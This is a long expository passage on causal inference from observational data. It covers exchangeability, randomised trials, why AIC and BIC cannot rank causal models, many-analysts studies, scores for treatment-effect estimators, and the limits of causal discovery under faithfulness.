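Errors in the records can produce the hospital's table even without confounding. Suppose the treatment does nothing and half of each group recovers. If the staff mistakenly record a fifth of the treated patients who stayed ill as recovered, and a fifth of the untreated patients who recovered as still ill, the recorded recovery rates are 60 per cent for treated patients and 40 per cent for untreated patients. The table would look the same if the records were accurate. Data can reveal some errors through impossible values or disagreements between two sources, and the hospital can estimate how often its records are wrong if someone re-examines some of the patients.

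Selection into the sample can bias the comparison in the same way. Suppose again that the treatment is useless and half of each group recovers, but only patients who return for a follow-up visit enter the database. Among the treated, 90 per cent of the patients who recovered return, compared with 60 per cent of those who didn't recover. Among the untreated, 60 per cent of the patients who recovered return, compared with 90 per cent of those who didn't. The database will again show recovery rates of 60 per cent for the treated and 40 per cent for the untreated. The hospital could compare the ages and diagnoses of patients who returned with those of patients who didn't, but it would still not know whether the missing patients recovered.

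### What can support exchangeability

*Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) explains what a direct check of exchangeability would require. It distinguishes the treatment a doctor selected from the treatment the patient took. To find out whether the doctor's selection carries information about the patient's health, we would compare patients who took the same treatment but whose doctors had selected different ones. Observational records don't allow this comparison, because every patient in them took the treatment the doctor selected.

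A randomised experiment separates the two. When treatment is assigned by coin flip, some patients whose doctors would have left them untreated get the treatment, and some whose doctors would have treated them do not. Before treatment begins, the two groups differ only by chance, so the treated group's recovery rate is a fair estimate of how the untreated group would have done with the treatment. A trial of 2,000 patients could produce exactly the hospital's table, with the same estimate and interval. We would have good reason to believe the trial's estimate because we know how the trial assigned the treatment.

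This kind of knowledge can also help when treatment isn't assigned by a coin flip. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) gives two conditions for a meaningful comparison when a doctor picks the treatment. We must know, or reasonably assume, how the doctor chose, and we must have data on the patient characteristics the doctor used. A hospital that was short of doses and held a lottery within each level of severity would meet both conditions. A hospital whose doctors relied on their overall impression of the patient would probably meet neither.

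*What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) expresses the missing knowledge as the chance of treatment among people who share a given outcome under treatment. Among hospital patients who would recover if treated, this chance is 50 per cent in World 1, 60 per cent in World 2 and 67 per cent in World 3. Dividing the 600 recoveries among treated patients by this chance correctly gives 1,200, 1,000 and 900 recoveries, respectively, if everyone were treated. Exchangeability is the assumption that this chance equals the chance of treatment among all patients, which is 50 per cent.

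Knowing how treatment was assigned is not always enough to identify the average effect. If a hospital treats everyone with a severity score above 50 and nobody else, we know the assignment rule exactly, but no score has both treated and untreated patients, so positivity fails. Cai and colleagues show that the average effect may still be identified, given assumptions about the shape of the outcome distributions. They also prove that any replacement for exchangeability and positivity must exclude every pair of possible worlds that would produce the same records but have different average effects.

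Good study design can remove other mistakes. Didelez (2024) cites Hernán and Robins's advice to plan an observational study so that it imitates a *target trial*, the experiment the researchers would have run if they could. They specify the trial's eligibility rules, the treatments it would compare and when follow-up would start, then apply these rules to the records. For example, a treated group that includes only patients who survived long enough to begin treatment will look healthier than it should. A trial would count patients from the day of assignment, so the observational study should too. Planning the study this way defines the treatment more clearly and avoids some selection problems. But doctors still chose who got the treatment, so the researchers must still defend exchangeability.

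### What an experiment still assumes

Random assignment makes people exchangeable with respect to the treatment they are assigned, which may differ from the treatment they take. Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 patients to a useless pill and 1,000 to no pill. In each group, half the cases are mild, with a 75 per cent recovery rate, and half are severe, with a 25 per cent rate. Only the patients with mild cases in the first group take the pill. Of these 500, 75 per cent recover, compared with 42 per cent of the other 1,500, so the pill appears to raise the recovery rate by 33 percentage points. Comparing the groups as assigned gives a recovery rate of 50 per cent in each, and so the correct effect of zero. But if the pill had worked, that comparison would have measured the effect of assigning it, which is smaller than the effect of taking it when half the patients assigned the pill don't take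 it.

The coin guarantees only positivity and exchangeability at the start of the trial. Outcomes are still needed for the people enrolled, and if patients drop out for reasons related to how they are doing, the trial has the same problem as the follow-up clinic. Accurate measurement, a well-defined treatment and the absence of interference also remain assumptions. Because of interference, a vaccine trial within a single town would underestimate the benefit, just as the observational comparison did. If the volunteers differ from the patients who will later get the treatment, applying the result to those patients takes a further assumption.

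### When every confounder is in the database

If a hospital records everything its doctors considered, exchangeability holds, and the adjustment formula would give the right answer with unlimited data. But Robins and Ritov (1997), in *Toward a curse of dimensionality appropriate (CODA) asymptotic theory for semi-parametric models*, showed that an estimate from a finite sample still has no guarantee of accuracy if the confounders take very many values.

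In World 2, where the treatment does nothing, suppose the hospital has recorded thirty yes-or-no facts about each patient that together determine severity. These facts have more than a billion possible combinations. If all are equally common, the odds are about 500 to 1 against any two of the 2,000 patients having the same combination. The adjustment formula compares treated and untreated patients with the same combination, so there are almost certainly no patients it can compare.

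The analyst has to use patients with similar combinations instead, which assumes that similar patients have a similar prognosis (a *smoothness* assumption). If severity depended on the thirty facts so irregularly that changing one answer could turn a mild case into a severe one, similar patients would not help predict a patient's prognosis. The records would look like World 1 with thirty irrelevant columns, and an analyst would probably report a benefit of about 20 points. A larger sample would eventually contain matches, but for any sample size, a long enough list of facts would cause the same problem. No sample size therefore guarantees a small error in every situation the assumptions permit, so no estimator is *uniformly consistent*.

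Knowing the probability of treatment solves the problem. Suppose that researchers had assigned the treatment at random in World 2, with a 70 per cent chance for combinations that happened to be mild cases and 30 per cent for those that happened to be severe. They could then weight each patient by one divided by the probability of the treatment that patient got. The weighted number of recoveries would be 525/0.7 + 75/0.3 = 1,000 out of 2,000 among the treated, and 225/0.3 + 175/0.7 = 1,000 out of 2,000 among the untreated. The estimated effect would correctly be zero, and the researchers would not have had to match patients or assume smoothness. In an observational study, the analyst would have to estimate those probabilities from the same records, in which nearly every combination appears at most once.

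Robins and Ritov also proved that a statistician who ignores the assignment probabilities cannot produce 95% intervals that both shrink as the sample grows and are guaranteed to contain the true effect at least 95% of the time, although a statistician who uses them can. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) concludes that experiments have an advantage even over observational studies with no hidden confounders.

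How much this matters in practice depends on the subject. The risk of death usually rises fairly steadily with age or blood pressure, and assuming that it does is often much safer than assuming that doctors recorded everything they acted on. Robins and Ritov themselves describe settings in which a Bayesian with definite prior beliefs would ignore the assignment probabilities.

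## Why data fit cannot rank competing causal analyses

Two analysts who get different estimates from the same records might try to settle the matter by checking whose model fits better. The basic measure of fit is the *likelihood*, L, which is the probability (or, for continuous variables, the probability density) that a fitted model gives to the observed data. A more complicated model can nearly always reach a higher likelihood, so analysts often use AIC or BIC, which add a penalty for complexity:

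AIC = 2k − 2 log L

BIC = k log n − 2 log L

Here k is the number of parameters the analyst estimated, n is the number of records, and lower scores are better. Analysts also compare prediction errors on records they held back. All of these measures depend only on what a model implies about the recorded variables. Observationally equivalent models imply the same things about those variables, so they get the same likelihood even if they differ on what causes what.

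### Two causal models with one score

Suppose X and Y are normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. In one model, X causes Y according to Y = 0.5X + noise, where the noise has variance 0.75. Raising X by one unit then raises Y by 0.5. In the other model, Y causes X according to X = 0.5Y + noise, where the noise also has variance 0.75, so raising X has no effect on Y.

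Both models imply the same joint distribution, and both require five estimates (a mean and a variance for the cause, and an intercept, a slope and a noise variance for the effect). In a sample of 1,000 pairs with exactly these means, variances and correlation, each model has a log-likelihood of −2,694, an AIC of 5,398 and a BIC of 5,423. A third model, in which a hidden factor causes both X and Y and the effect of X on Y is again 0, can also match the distribution.

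We can write any joint distribution of two variables, normal or not, as P(x)P(y | x) or as P(y)P(x | y). A model in which X causes Y and a model in which Y causes X can therefore fit any data equally well, unless the analyst restricts the form of the relationship.

With three or more variables, fit can rule out some causal diagrams. If A and Y both cause M and have no other connection, A and Y should be unassociated, so a clear correlation between them counts against that diagram. But A → M → Y, A ← M → Y and A ← M ← Y all imply that A and Y are unassociated among people with the same M. Diagrams like these, which imply the same independences, are *Markov equivalent*. Verma and Pearl showed in 1990 that two diagrams without hidden common causes are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders between unconnected variables.

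When all the variables are normal with linear relationships, or all are categorical with no restrictions on the probabilities, equivalent diagrams have the same likelihood, AIC and BIC. Three variables allow 25 diagrams without loops, which fall into 11 equivalence classes. If an arrow connects every pair of variables, all six possible causal orders have the same scores. Algorithms that search for causal diagrams can use the data to choose between classes, but they need further assumptions to choose a diagram within a class.

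### How a better fit can give a worse answer

Analysts compare regressions more often than whole diagrams, and one regression may fit much better than another. Let A be how much someone exercises, M their fitness and Y a health score. Suppose M = A + noise and Y = M + noise, where A and both noise terms have variance 1.

A regression of health on exercise alone gives a coefficient of 1 and an R-squared of 1/3. Adding fitness to the regression lowers the coefficient on exercise to 0 and raises R-squared to 2/3. With 1,000 people, AIC improves by about 691 points, and many analysts treat a difference of 10 as decisive.

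If exercise causes fitness, the poorly fitting regression is right, because exercise improves health by improving fitness. But the same data could also arise if fit people choose to exercise more. Let fitness M have variance 2, and let exercise A = M/2 + noise, with noise variance 1/2. The joint distribution of exercise, fitness and health is the same as before, but exercise now has no effect on health, and the regression that includes fitness is right.

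| | True effect of exercise | Estimate without fitness (R² = 1/3) | Estimate with fitness (R² = 2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise causes fitness | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fitness causes exercise | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Adding fitness to a model that predicts health from exercise raises the model's R-squared, because fitness helps predict health. The increase is the same whether fitness is a confounder or the means by which exercise improves health.

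Epidemiologists encountered a real example of this problem in the 1960s, now called the *birthweight paradox*. Babies of mothers who smoked died more often than other babies, but among low-birthweight babies, those whose mothers smoked died less often. Some researchers took this as a reason to doubt that smoking was harmful. A likely explanation is that smoking makes many otherwise healthy babies small, while a small baby whose mother did not smoke is more likely to have a more dangerous problem, such as a birth defect.

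Here is an invented example in which smoking adds half a percentage point to every baby's risk of death, and birthweight itself has no effect:

| | Smokers' babies | Deaths | Non-smokers' babies | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low birthweight, with a defect | 200 | 41 | 200 | 40 |
| Low birthweight, no defect | 1,800 | 18 | 600 | 3 |
| Normal birthweight | 8,000 | 80 | 9,200 | 46 |
| All | 10,000 | 139 | 10,000 | 89 |

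Among the small babies, 3.0 per cent of those born to smokers die, compared with 5.4 per cent of the others. If nobody recorded the defects, an analyst who adjusts for birthweight estimates that smoking adds only 0.09 percentage points to the risk of death. The unadjusted comparison correctly gives 0.5. But birthweight predicts death well here, and including it improves AIC by about 136 points. An analyst who chose by AIC would therefore pick the adjusted estimate, which misses most of the harm.

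A variable can also mislead when the treatment has no effect on it, as in M-bias. Suppose researchers ask whether missing years of school raises adult blood sugar, and they have a record of the mother's blood sugar. Childhood poverty (U₁) affects both schooling and the mother's blood sugar, while inherited risk (U₂) affects the blood sugar of mother and child. The researchers have no record of either. In suitable units, let

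- schooling missed: A = U₁ + noise
- mother's blood sugar: Z = U₁ + U₂
- own blood sugar: Y = A + U₂ + noise

where the hidden factors and the noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1. The true effect of A on Y is 1. A regression on A alone gives 1, with an R-squared of 1/2. Adding Z raises R-squared to 2/3 but lowers the estimate to 2/3, which is wrong. A rival model without U₁ and U₂, in which the mother's blood sugar is an ordinary confounder, reproduces the joint distribution exactly. If the rival is true, the effect really is 2/3 and the better-fitting regression is right.

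### Tests that eliminate some estimators

An analyst can test whether the assumptions behind an estimator conflict with the data, instead of comparing how well models fit. In *Choosing Among Alternative Nonexperimental Methods For Estimating The Impact*, Heckman and Hotz (1989) applied such *specification tests* to the job-training programme that LaLonde had used to compare observational methods with an experiment. One test applies an estimator to earnings from before the programme, when the training cannot yet have had an effect. If the estimated effect in those years is large, the estimator is probably biased.

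Heckman and Hotz report that simple tests eliminated the estimators that disagreed with the experiment. This is evidence that data can help analysts choose between causal methods, but it comes from one programme, and the experimental answer was already known.

The tests also can't rank the estimators that pass. Suppose trainees and a comparison group both earned $10,000 a year before a course, and afterwards the trainees earned $12,000 while the others still earned $10,000. The comparison passes the test and gives an estimated effect of $2,000. But perhaps the trainees enrolled because they had just decided to look for better work, and would have earned $12,000 without the course. The true effect would then be zero, but the records would be the same, so the comparison would still pass. A model in which the trainees' motivation changed fits as well as a model in which the course works. Some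 estimators also assume so little about the recorded variables that no specification test could reject them, but this does not make their causal assumptions more likely to be true.

### What happens when many teams analyse the same data

Since 2018, several large projects have given many researchers the same data and the same question to see how much their answers differ. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players and 3,147 referees. After a first round of analysis, the teams reviewed one another's methods without seeing the results, and could then revise their own analyses.

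The final estimates ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89, meaning slightly lower odds of a red card for the players with the darkest skin, to 2.93, or almost three times the odds. The median was 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive relationship and nine did not. Most of the confidence intervals overlapped, but three teams reported 95% intervals that did not overlap one another (1.01 to 1.05, 1.20 to 1.21 and 1.70 to 1.72). Some of the spread may come from converting different measures into odds ratios.

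The teams used 21 combinations of adjustment variables. Six teams adjusted for a player's goals, even though goals are partly a result of red cards, because a player who is sent off has less time to score. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and their colleagues' ratings of the analyses did not readily explain the differences in results. Silberzahn and colleagues state that their data could not identify causal relations. The wording of the question also left room for disagreement. Some teams estimated the overall difference between players, others tried to isolate discrimination, and some chose variables by how well they explained red cards.

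In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked a more clearly causal question, whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. They gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries, and 71 teams produced numerical results from 1,253 models. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17 per cent significantly positive, and the rest not significantly different from zero. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of their 89 conclusions, supported it in 23, and judged that the data could not test it in 12.

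The organisers looked for explanations in 107 analytic decisions and in the researchers' expertise and attitudes, but 95 per cent of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained. The results need not have been random, because the effect of one decision can depend on the others. Decisions considered separately may therefore explain little even if their combination determines the result. When Breznau and colleagues had a computer run 2,304 combinations of model choices, 23 decisions still explained only about 16 per cent of the variation.

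Critics of the red-card study blamed much of the disagreement on its vague question. *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Portner, 2025) tested this idea with 146 teams. Each team estimated how an American programme affected eligible people's chances of working full-time. The programme gives some immigrants who arrived as children protection from deportation. In the first round, the teams chose their own methods. In the second, the organisers specified the treated and untreated groups and told the teams to compare how employment changed in each. In the third, they also supplied cleaned data.

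| Round | Median estimate (points) | Middle half of estimates | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 3.0 | 1.4 to 5.1 | −4.9 to 66 |
| Shared design | 3.2 | 1.5 to 5.8 | −39 to 85 |
| Shared design and cleaned data | 5.0 | 3.1 to 5.8 | −81 to 65 |

The middle estimates were fairly close together even in the first round. Specifying the design did not bring them closer, partly because many teams did not follow the instructions exactly, but giving teams cleaned data did. Researchers' backgrounds and peer review explained little of the variation in estimates. The correlation between a team's first and third estimates was only 0.02.

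The closer agreement in the last round does not show that 5 points is more accurate than 3. The organisers chose the comparison group, and if its employment would have changed differently anyway, every team that used it has the same bias in its estimate.

AIC and BIC couldn't have settled the disagreement either. These scores can only compare models fitted to the same outcomes for the same people, and the teams' first-round samples ranged from 681 people to more than 29 million.

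Analysts also disagree when the questions are not hand-picked. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) reports 504 reanalyses of 100 published studies. About 34 per cent of the new effect sizes came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 74 per cent of the reanalyses reached the same conclusion. Every reanalyst agreed with the original conclusion for nearly half of the experimental studies, but for fewer than a third of the observational studies. Self-rated expertise again made no clear difference. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI analysts given the same data and hypothesis also disagreed, producing estimates that ranged from negative to positive.

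Some of the disagreements may not be errors. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) points out that analyses of one causal question may estimate effects for different groups. Suppose a drug improves the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points for the 40 per cent of patients who would get it from some doctors but not from others, and by 5 points for everyone else. An analysis based on differences between doctors' prescribing habits could correctly report 20 points, while an analysis of all patients could correctly report 11. A measure of fit cannot show which group matters for the decision at hand.

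### When analysts share their causal assumptions

Fit is much more useful when the analysts agree on what to adjust for. Suppose a treatment does nothing, age is the only confounder, and the three age groups are equally large:

| | Chance of treatment | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 20% | 10% |
| Middle-aged | 80% | 12% |
| Old | 20% | 50% |

One analyst assumes that the risk of death rises by the same amount from each age group to the next, and estimates that the treatment lowers the risk by 10 percentage points. The other allows each age group its own risk and correctly finds no effect. The second model also fits better, with an R-squared of about 19 per cent compared with 16 per cent. Both analysts accept exchangeability within age groups, so they disagree only about how the risk of death varies with age, which they can check against the data.

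*Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* (Dorie, Hill and colleagues, 2017) provides broader evidence from a competition between 30 causal methods. The competition used real data on pregnancies for the background variables and simulated the treatment and the outcome. Methods that modelled the outcome flexibly, allowing for curves and interactions, usually did best. The organisers had made sure that exchangeability held, because without it the entrants would have had "to guess at our invented science". The results therefore support flexible modelling once an analyst has measured the confounders, but they do not show how to find out whether any are missing. Dorie and colleagues note that when analyses of real data disagree, the data cannot show which is most accurate.

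Even with no hidden confounders, the model that best predicts outcomes may not give the best estimate of a causal effect. If age changes a patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points and a drug changes it by 2, a model that captures the effect of age accurately but ignores the drug may predict better than a model with the right drug effect and a crude adjustment for age.

### Scores for individual effects

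Statisticians have designed other scores for this problem, mainly to choose between estimates of τ(X), the average effect of a treatment among people with the same measured characteristics X. Researchers often call these averages individual effects, although two people with the same X may respond differently.

The *R-score* starts with two predictions for each patient: m(X), the chance of recovery, and e(X), the chance of treatment. It then averages the square of

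[Y − m(X)] − τ̂(X) × [A − e(X)]

where τ̂(X) is the estimated effect under evaluation. If the treatment works, treated patients should do better than m(X) by an amount that τ̂(X) predicts, and untreated patients should do worse. A lower score means that the estimated effect accounts better for these differences.

The *doubly robust score* constructs a substitute for the missing individual effect. Let μ₁(X) and μ₀(X) be the predicted recovery rates with and without treatment. The substitute is

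μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) + A[Y − μ₁(X)]/e(X) − (1 − A)[Y − μ₀(X)]/[1 − e(X)]

and the score is the average squared difference between this substitute and τ̂(X). Under exchangeability and positivity, the substitute is right on average for each X if either the recovery predictions or the treatment probabilities are right.

A newer approach estimates only the difference between two candidates' squared errors, called the *relative error*. The square of the unknown effect τ cancels in this difference, since (τ̂₁ − τ)² − (τ̂₂ − τ)² = τ̂₁² − τ̂₂² − 2(τ̂₁ − τ̂₂)τ, which makes the comparison less sensitive to mistakes in estimating τ. *A Relative Error-Based Evaluation Framework of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) develops a version that gives valid confidence intervals even if the recovery models are wrong, provided that the estimated treatment probabilities are accurate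 enough.

All three scores assume exchangeability. To see what happens when it fails, we can apply them to the hospital's 2,000 records, for which the true effect is +20 points in World 1, 0 in World 2 and −10 in World 3. With no background variables on record, each candidate is a single number for everyone:

| Candidate effect | R-score | Doubly robust score | True squared error, World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
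|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 points | 0.2400 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.2500 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.01 |
| −10 points | 0.2625 | 1.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |

Both scores rank +20 first and −10 last in every world because the records are the same. This ranking is correct in World 1 but the exact reverse of the true ranking in World 3. For example, the estimated relative error between +20 and 0 is −0.04, which makes +20 look better, but the true difference in World 3 is +0.08, so 0 is the better estimate.

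Researchers usually test causal estimation methods on semi-simulated data, which combine real background variables with simulated outcomes. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) examined whether methods that do well on such data also do well on real data. It compared 19 methods on 112 semi-simulated datasets and five real ones, the largest with nearly 14 million records.

On the semi-simulated data, the method with the smallest error in individual effects ranked tenth to thirteenth, on average, on three measures of how well a method identifies the people who benefit most. These measures can disagree with the error because adding 10 points to every estimated effect would make the estimates much less accurate without changing the order of the patients. But rankings also changed between semi-simulated and real data when Panagopoulos used the same measures on both. A comparison of six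 methods on advertising data used the same people and treatments with either real or simulated outcomes. The top method differed between the two versions, although several methods did well in both.

These results are a reason not to choose a method from simulations alone, but they don't show which method was most accurate on the real data. Panagopoulos notes that nobody can check whether a method has recovered the individual effects in real data. The study's measures for real data use recorded outcomes and also rely on exchangeability. One of them compares a method's average estimated effect with the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people. In World 3, a method would score perfectly on that measure if it estimated a 20-point benefit from a harmful treatment.

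## The view that data can reveal causes with only general assumptions

Causal diagrams that imply the same independences fit the data equally well, but the data can rule out a diagram that implies independences they don't show. In the early 1990s, the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines and the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma built a theory on this fact. They claimed that an analyst can work out some of what causes what from patterns of association, even with little knowledge of the subject and possibly some missed confounders. Their work started the field of *causal discovery*.

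Carnegie Mellon University, where Spirtes and Scheines worked, says on a page about its philosophy department that correlation cannot settle the causal relationship between two variables, but that "under plausible assumptions" it can settle some relationships among three or more. The idea also had a practical motive. Spirtes (2010) recalls that older statistics books often used examples with fewer than ten variables, from subjects where analysts could plausibly supply background knowledge, and contrasts these with newer domains.

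### Faithfulness

The theory rests on two assumptions that link a causal diagram to the data. The *Markov assumption* is that a variable, given its direct causes, is unassociated with everything except its own effects. *Faithfulness* is the assumption that there are no other independences, so if two variables are unassociated, it is because an arrow is missing from the diagram and not because effects happen to cancel out.

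Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, give an example of the coincidence that faithfulness excludes. Let X be the number of cigarettes a person smokes in a year, Y a later measure of disease, and Z everything that affects both. All three are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and nobody has recorded Z:

X = aZ + noise

Y = bX + cZ + noise

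The effect of smoking (X) on Y is b, and the correlation between X and Y is b + ac, where ac is the contribution of confounding. If b = 0.72, a = 0.9 and c = −0.8, the correlation is 0.72 − 0.72 = 0, because confounding exactly cancels the large effect of smoking.

Suppose Z comes first in time, X second and Y third. There are eight possible diagrams, depending on which of the three arrows exist. If we assume faithfulness, X and Y are associated in five of them. The other three have no arrow from X to Y, so an analyst who finds no association can conclude that X does not cause Y, even without having measured Z. If there is an association, the analyst can't draw a conclusion, because some of the five diagrams include that arrow and some don't. This would be the result for the hospital's table of treatment and recovery.

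The main defence of faithfulness is that effects have zero probability of cancelling exactly if their sizes are drawn from a smooth distribution. This is because the values of a, b and c that satisfy b = −ac form a surface in three-dimensional space, and a surface has no volume. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines made this argument in 1993, and Meek made it in *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks* (1995). Pearl argues that an independence that depends on exact numbers is unstable, because it would vanish if any of the effects changed slightly. Robins and colleagues add that many researchers already rely on something like faithfulness when they drop variables with small regression coefficients from a causal study.

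Some cancellations are deliberate, though. Suppose doctors give each patient just enough of a drug to bring their blood pressure down to the same target. Patients with worse hypertension get higher doses, and everyone ends up at about the same pressure. The drug works, but dose and final blood pressure look unrelated because the doctors chose each dose well.

### How three variables can reveal a cause

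Faithfulness can also establish that a cause exists. Robins and colleagues describe a pattern among three variables from which the conclusion "Y causes Z" follows. To make it concrete, let X be the cigarette tax where a person grew up, Y how much the person smokes, and Z lung damage later in life. Hidden factors may affect any two of them. Suppose the data show that

- tax and smoking are associated, including among people with the same lung damage;
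- smoking and lung damage are associated, including among people who faced the same tax;
- tax and lung damage are associated, but not among people who smoke the same amount.

The argument goes by elimination:

1. Tax has no effect on the lungs except through smoking, and no hidden factor affects both tax and the lungs. Either would leave tax and lung damage associated among people who smoke the same amount.
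2. No hidden factor affects both smoking and the lungs. Suppose stress did. Among people who smoke twenty a day, those who faced a high tax would then tend to be more stressed, because something must have outweighed the price. Since stress also damages the lungs, tax and lung damage would be associated among these people, and they aren't.
3. Smoking and lung damage are still associated, and the damage came later. The only remaining explanation is that smoking causes it.

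Step 2 rules out a hidden confounder without anyone having measured it. This works because smoking would be a collider between tax and stress if stress were a confounder. Suppose the variables have variance 1, tax changes smoking by −0.6 and smoking changes lung damage by 0.5. The correlation between tax and lung damage is then −0.3, the product of the other two correlations, so it vanishes among people who smoke the same amount. If stress also raised both smoking and lung damage by 0.4, the correlation between smoking and damage would rise to 0.66. The product would then be −0.396, but the correlation between tax and damage would still be −0.3. Tax and damage would therefore be correlated among people who smoke the same amount, and the analyst could detect the confounding.

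However, this conclusion depends on faithfulness. Suppose smoking is harmless, stress raises smoking and lung damage by 0.4 as before, and places with high taxes also have cleaner air, which lowers lung damage by 0.15. The correlation between smoking and damage is now 0.25, and the correlation between tax and damage is −0.15, which again equals −0.6 × 0.25. Because the pattern is the same, the analyst would wrongly conclude that smoking causes lung damage, with an effect of 0.25. The argument is therefore compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, because rival models still exist, but any that give a different answer require numbers that match by chance.

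It is also unclear why real data should fit a causal diagram so neatly. Robins and colleagues cite a count of 18,300 different sets of independences that can hold among four variables, of which diagrams can faithfully represent fewer than 1,000. They study diagrams anyway because diagrams give a clear account of how causes could have produced the data. Versions of the theory that allow for hidden variables cover more of these sets, but still only a small fraction.

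### Non-normal noise and changing conditions

Data can also contain clues to causal direction besides independences. Two normally distributed variables with a linear relationship fit X → Y and Y → X equally well, but Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006), in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*, showed that only one direction fits if the noise is not normal. Their method, LiNGAM, applies to continuous variables, but two coin flips illustrate the principle. Let X be 1 or −1, depending on the first flip, and let Y = X + E, where E is 1 or −1, depending on the second. Subtracting X from Y leaves E, which is independent of X.

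In the reverse model, Y causes X. The best straight line for predicting X from Y is Y/2, and the leftover is X − Y/2. The leftover is always 0 when Y is 2 or −2, but it is 1 or −1 when Y is 0. The leftover therefore depends on Y, even though the two are uncorrelated, so it can't be independent noise and the reverse model fails.

LiNGAM assumes that all relationships are linear, and it assumes away hidden confounders, the main difficulty in observational research. In *Estimation of linear, non-gaussian causal models in the presence of confounding latent variables*, Hoyer and colleagues (2006) allowed hidden confounders and found that at most a finite set of models then fits the data. If the noise in the cigarette equations were non-normal, two effects would fit, 0.72 and −0.17, because the hidden factor and the noise in X can swap roles. *Learning Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models in the Presence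 of Latent Variables* (2019) proves that, given faithfulness, data can still determine the causal order of the observed variables, though not always the sizes of the effects.

Changes in conditions can also help identify causes. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) use the fact that a causal model should predict equally well after an intervention, while other models may not. Suppose Y = X + noise and W = Y + noise, where both noise terms have variance 1. If X has variance 1 in one setting and 4 in another, the slope for predicting Y from X is 1 in both. The slope for predicting Y from its effect W changes from 0.67 to 0.83. An analyst can therefore discard W and keep X. Peters and colleagues show that this approach yields valid confidence intervals in many situations.

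However, the settings must differ in ways that change the causes without changing how the outcome comes about, and a hidden confounder can make this condition fail. In World 2, the treatment does nothing, but 70 per cent of treated patients have mild disease, compared with 30 per cent of untreated patients. Suppose a second hospital has the same percentages of mild disease in each group but treats 70 per cent of its patients instead of half. Recovery rates are again 60 per cent for treated patients and 40 per cent for untreated patients. The overall recovery rate is higher than in the first hospital (54 per cent compared with 50), but the relationship between treatment and recovery is the same. An analyst looking for stable relationships would conclude that the useless treatment works. To rule out this error, the analyst has to know what differs between the hospitals.

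### Right in the limit, but with no deadline

Robins and colleagues, including Scheines and Spirtes, two of the founders of causal discovery, asked what can be guaranteed from a real sample if faithfulness is assumed. They compared two kinds of guarantee, pointwise and uniform consistency, which are unrelated to the consistency assumption about treatments. Let θ(P) be the true effect when P is the distribution of all the variables, including hidden ones, and let θ̂ₙ be the estimate from n records. A result of "no conclusion" does not count as an error.

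A *pointwise guarantee* means that, for every faithful P and every margin ε > 0,

Pr(|θ̂ₙ − θ(P)| > ε) → 0 as n grows

A *uniform guarantee* means that the worst case also goes to zero:

sup over all faithful P of Pr(|θ̂ₙ − θ(P)| > ε) → 0 as n grows

A pointwise guarantee means that a large enough sample will almost always give the right answer, but how large depends on the truth the analyst is trying to discover. A uniform guarantee provides a single sample size that is large enough whatever the truth is.

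The cigarette example shows the difference. The effect of smoking stays at 0.72 and a stays at 0.9, while c approaches −0.8. The last column gives the number of people an analyst needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the correlation at the 5 per cent level.

| c | Correlation of smoking and disease | Faithful? | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 0.09 | Yes | About 970 |
| −0.79 | 0.009 | Yes | About 97,000 |
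| −0.799 | 0.0009 | Yes | About 9.7 million |
| −0.8 | 0 | No | No number is enough |

Faithfulness excludes only the last row. When c = −0.79, about 94 per cent of samples of 1,000 people would show no significant correlation, and an analyst who assumed faithfulness would conclude from such a sample that smoking does not cause the disease. More data would eventually change that conclusion, but for any sample size, some other case that satisfies faithfulness would need a larger sample.

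Robins and colleagues proved that no cleverer procedure avoids this problem. Leaving aside procedures that never reach a conclusion, their main results are:

- With two observed variables and a possible hidden confounder, some tests of whether the effect is zero have a pointwise guarantee, but none has a uniform one. Without faithfulness, there isn't even a pointwise guarantee. The pattern that revealed "Y causes Z" also has only a pointwise guarantee.
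- No confidence interval for the effect can both remain valid for every faithful distribution and shrink to the true value.
- In linear models with normal noise, measuring more variables doesn't help. There is still no uniform guarantee if the diagram might include further hidden ones.

The results apply to independence tests, Bayesian tests and searches that use AIC or BIC. Wasserman, a coauthor, writes in his lecture notes *Causal Inference* that the only valid interval therefore covers the whole number line, no matter how many records there are.

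### Why no procedure can do better

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a test has a uniform guarantee and, in some situation with no effect, almost always returns "no effect" once the sample is large. In such a situation, for example, treatment and recovery might each depend on a separate fair coin.

In the other coin model, treatment and recovery are also unassociated, but treating everyone would raise the recovery rate by 25 percentage points. That model is unfaithful, but a tiny change in its probabilities makes it faithful, creates a slight association and leaves the effect at about 25 points. For any n, we can make the change so small that n records from this model are almost impossible to distinguish from n records of two independent coins. The test uses only those records, so its result will almost always be "no effect" here too. Therefore, no sample size makes the test reliable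 in all cases.

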